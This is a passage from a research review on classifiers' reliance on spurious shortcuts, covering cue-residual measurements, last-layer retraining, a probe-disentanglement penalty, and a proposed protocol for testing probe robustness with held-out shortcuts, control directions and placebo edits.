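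In 86–93% of cases, this replacement stopped working beyond a certain point in the network, typically 57–66% of the way through. By then the cue's influence had spread to other parts of the image representation. The best correction before that point gave worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best correction after it.

Direction noise acts even later, on the final embedding, but it applies to the whole embedding, whereas Wang and Lu replaced only the values at the cue's original location. Whether a cue has spread across the image makes no difference to a probe, as long as the cue moves the final embedding in a consistent direction. Their result is therefore more of a concern for corrections that depend on location, such as masking part of a late layer.

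Their measurements of last-layer retraining are more relevant to probes. They define a "cue residual" as the distance between a classifier's predictions with and without the cue, divided by the same distance for the original network. A value of 0 means the cue has no influence left. DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 89.8% but left a residual of 0.61. On UrbanCars, it raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 66.2% and left a residual of 0.68.

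By this definition, an uncorrected network should have a residual of exactly 1, yet Wang and Lu report 0.89 and 0.92. Comparing methods with one another is therefore safer than interpreting each value on its own. Their own method, which replaces the cue's values at a layer chosen for each image, had residuals of 0.14 and 0.17, but it requires the cue's location in the image.

A cue can also remain easy to detect without doing much harm. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on text with one of three shortcuts. The first was letter case, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The second was a speaker label at the start of the text that matched the sentiment. The third was word overlap between two sentences, which often coincides with one sentence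 implying the other.

Singh trained one linear classifier to detect the task label and another to detect the shortcut, and measured the cosine similarity between their weight vectors. A training penalty then pushed the two directions apart. For the capitals and word-overlap shortcuts, whose directions had been partly aligned with the task direction, the penalty raised accuracy on text where the shortcut did not help. For the speaker label, the directions were already almost perpendicular and the penalty made no real difference, even though the speaker label was almost perfectly detectable.

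These figures need replication. The penalty raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four successful comparisons and lowered it by exactly 0.2 points in both unsuccessful ones, which is very unlikely in separate experiments. Singh also tested each correction only on the shortcut it targeted, so we can't tell from the study whether robustness transfers to other shortcuts. The study's idea could still help researchers choose which shortcuts to test, since a shortcut that the original probe hardly uses is a poor test of a correction.

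### A test protocol

To find out how far the robustness of a probe trained with direction noise extends, one could proceed as follows.

1. Choose several held-out shortcuts before estimating the noise direction. For redness, these might be pink tints, rulers, hair and a bluish tint.
2. Edit each shortcut at several strengths and in several forms, and record how the scores of the old and new probes change.
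3. Repeat the training with noise along control directions, and repeat the testing with placebo edits.
4. Report accuracy for every combination of class and shortcut, including combinations in which several shortcuts conflict with the label.
5. Test both probes on unedited images from another source.

The held-out shortcuts should include some that the original probe clearly uses. Changes in the probe's score reveal these better than changes in its answer. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, Alavi found that randomising one rarely changed an answer, because the others outweighed it. A test based on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test based on scores found all eight. Because retraining can change the scale of the scores, it helps to divide each score change by the within-class standard deviation of that probe's scores when comparing two probes.

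Edits of increasing strength show whether a probe is stable over the range that occurs in practice. For redness, one could multiply the red channel by 1.1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2, first in the whole photograph and then only in the skin around the lesion. Adding warm lighting and sunburn would test other forms of redness. None of these edits should be used to choose the strength of the noise.

The edits are also worth checking, because a probe will look robust to an edit that changes nothing. When Alavi used an image generator to change the background of bird photographs, the validator accepted 92.5% of the edits as applied, but a separate detector found the intended background in only 53% of those.

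Shuffling the activations and forming new strong and weak groups can provide the control directions, as described for the melanoma experiment. With 19 controls, the concept direction would have a larger effect than all of them by chance one time in 20. The comparison matters for held-out shortcuts as well as for the targeted one.

A placebo edit performs the same operation without changing the shortcut. For example, the placebo for removing a ruler could be moving it. Alavi first compared background swaps and similar edits with slight blurring and changes in brightness. In that comparison, 14 of 64 placebo edits seemed to show that the classifier used a shortcut. After Alavi added a placebo of the same kind to the comparison, none of them did, and all 34 real effects from the first round remained.

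With several shortcuts, many combinations of class and shortcut will be rare, so they will usually have to come from edited images. Alavi predicted accuracy on images with several conflicting shortcuts almost perfectly from the score changes each shortcut caused on its own (R² = 0.996). For a linear probe, such predictions could show which combinations to test first. The combinations would still need testing, because several edits to one photograph may not move its embedding by the sum of their separate effects.

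Both probes should classify the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. If each probe is 80% accurate and is tested on a separate sample of 400 images from a group, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If both are tested on the same 400 images and exactly one probe is right on 10% of them, the standard error is about 1.6 points. Retraining the probes several times, as suggested for the melanoma experiment, would show how much the difference varies between runs.

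The test on images from another hospital should measure AUC as well as accuracy, because of the threshold effect described earlier. The new images will differ from the old ones in many ways besides redness. Comparing the probes within and across groups of images with similar redness would help show whether any improvement comes from the correction's intended effect.
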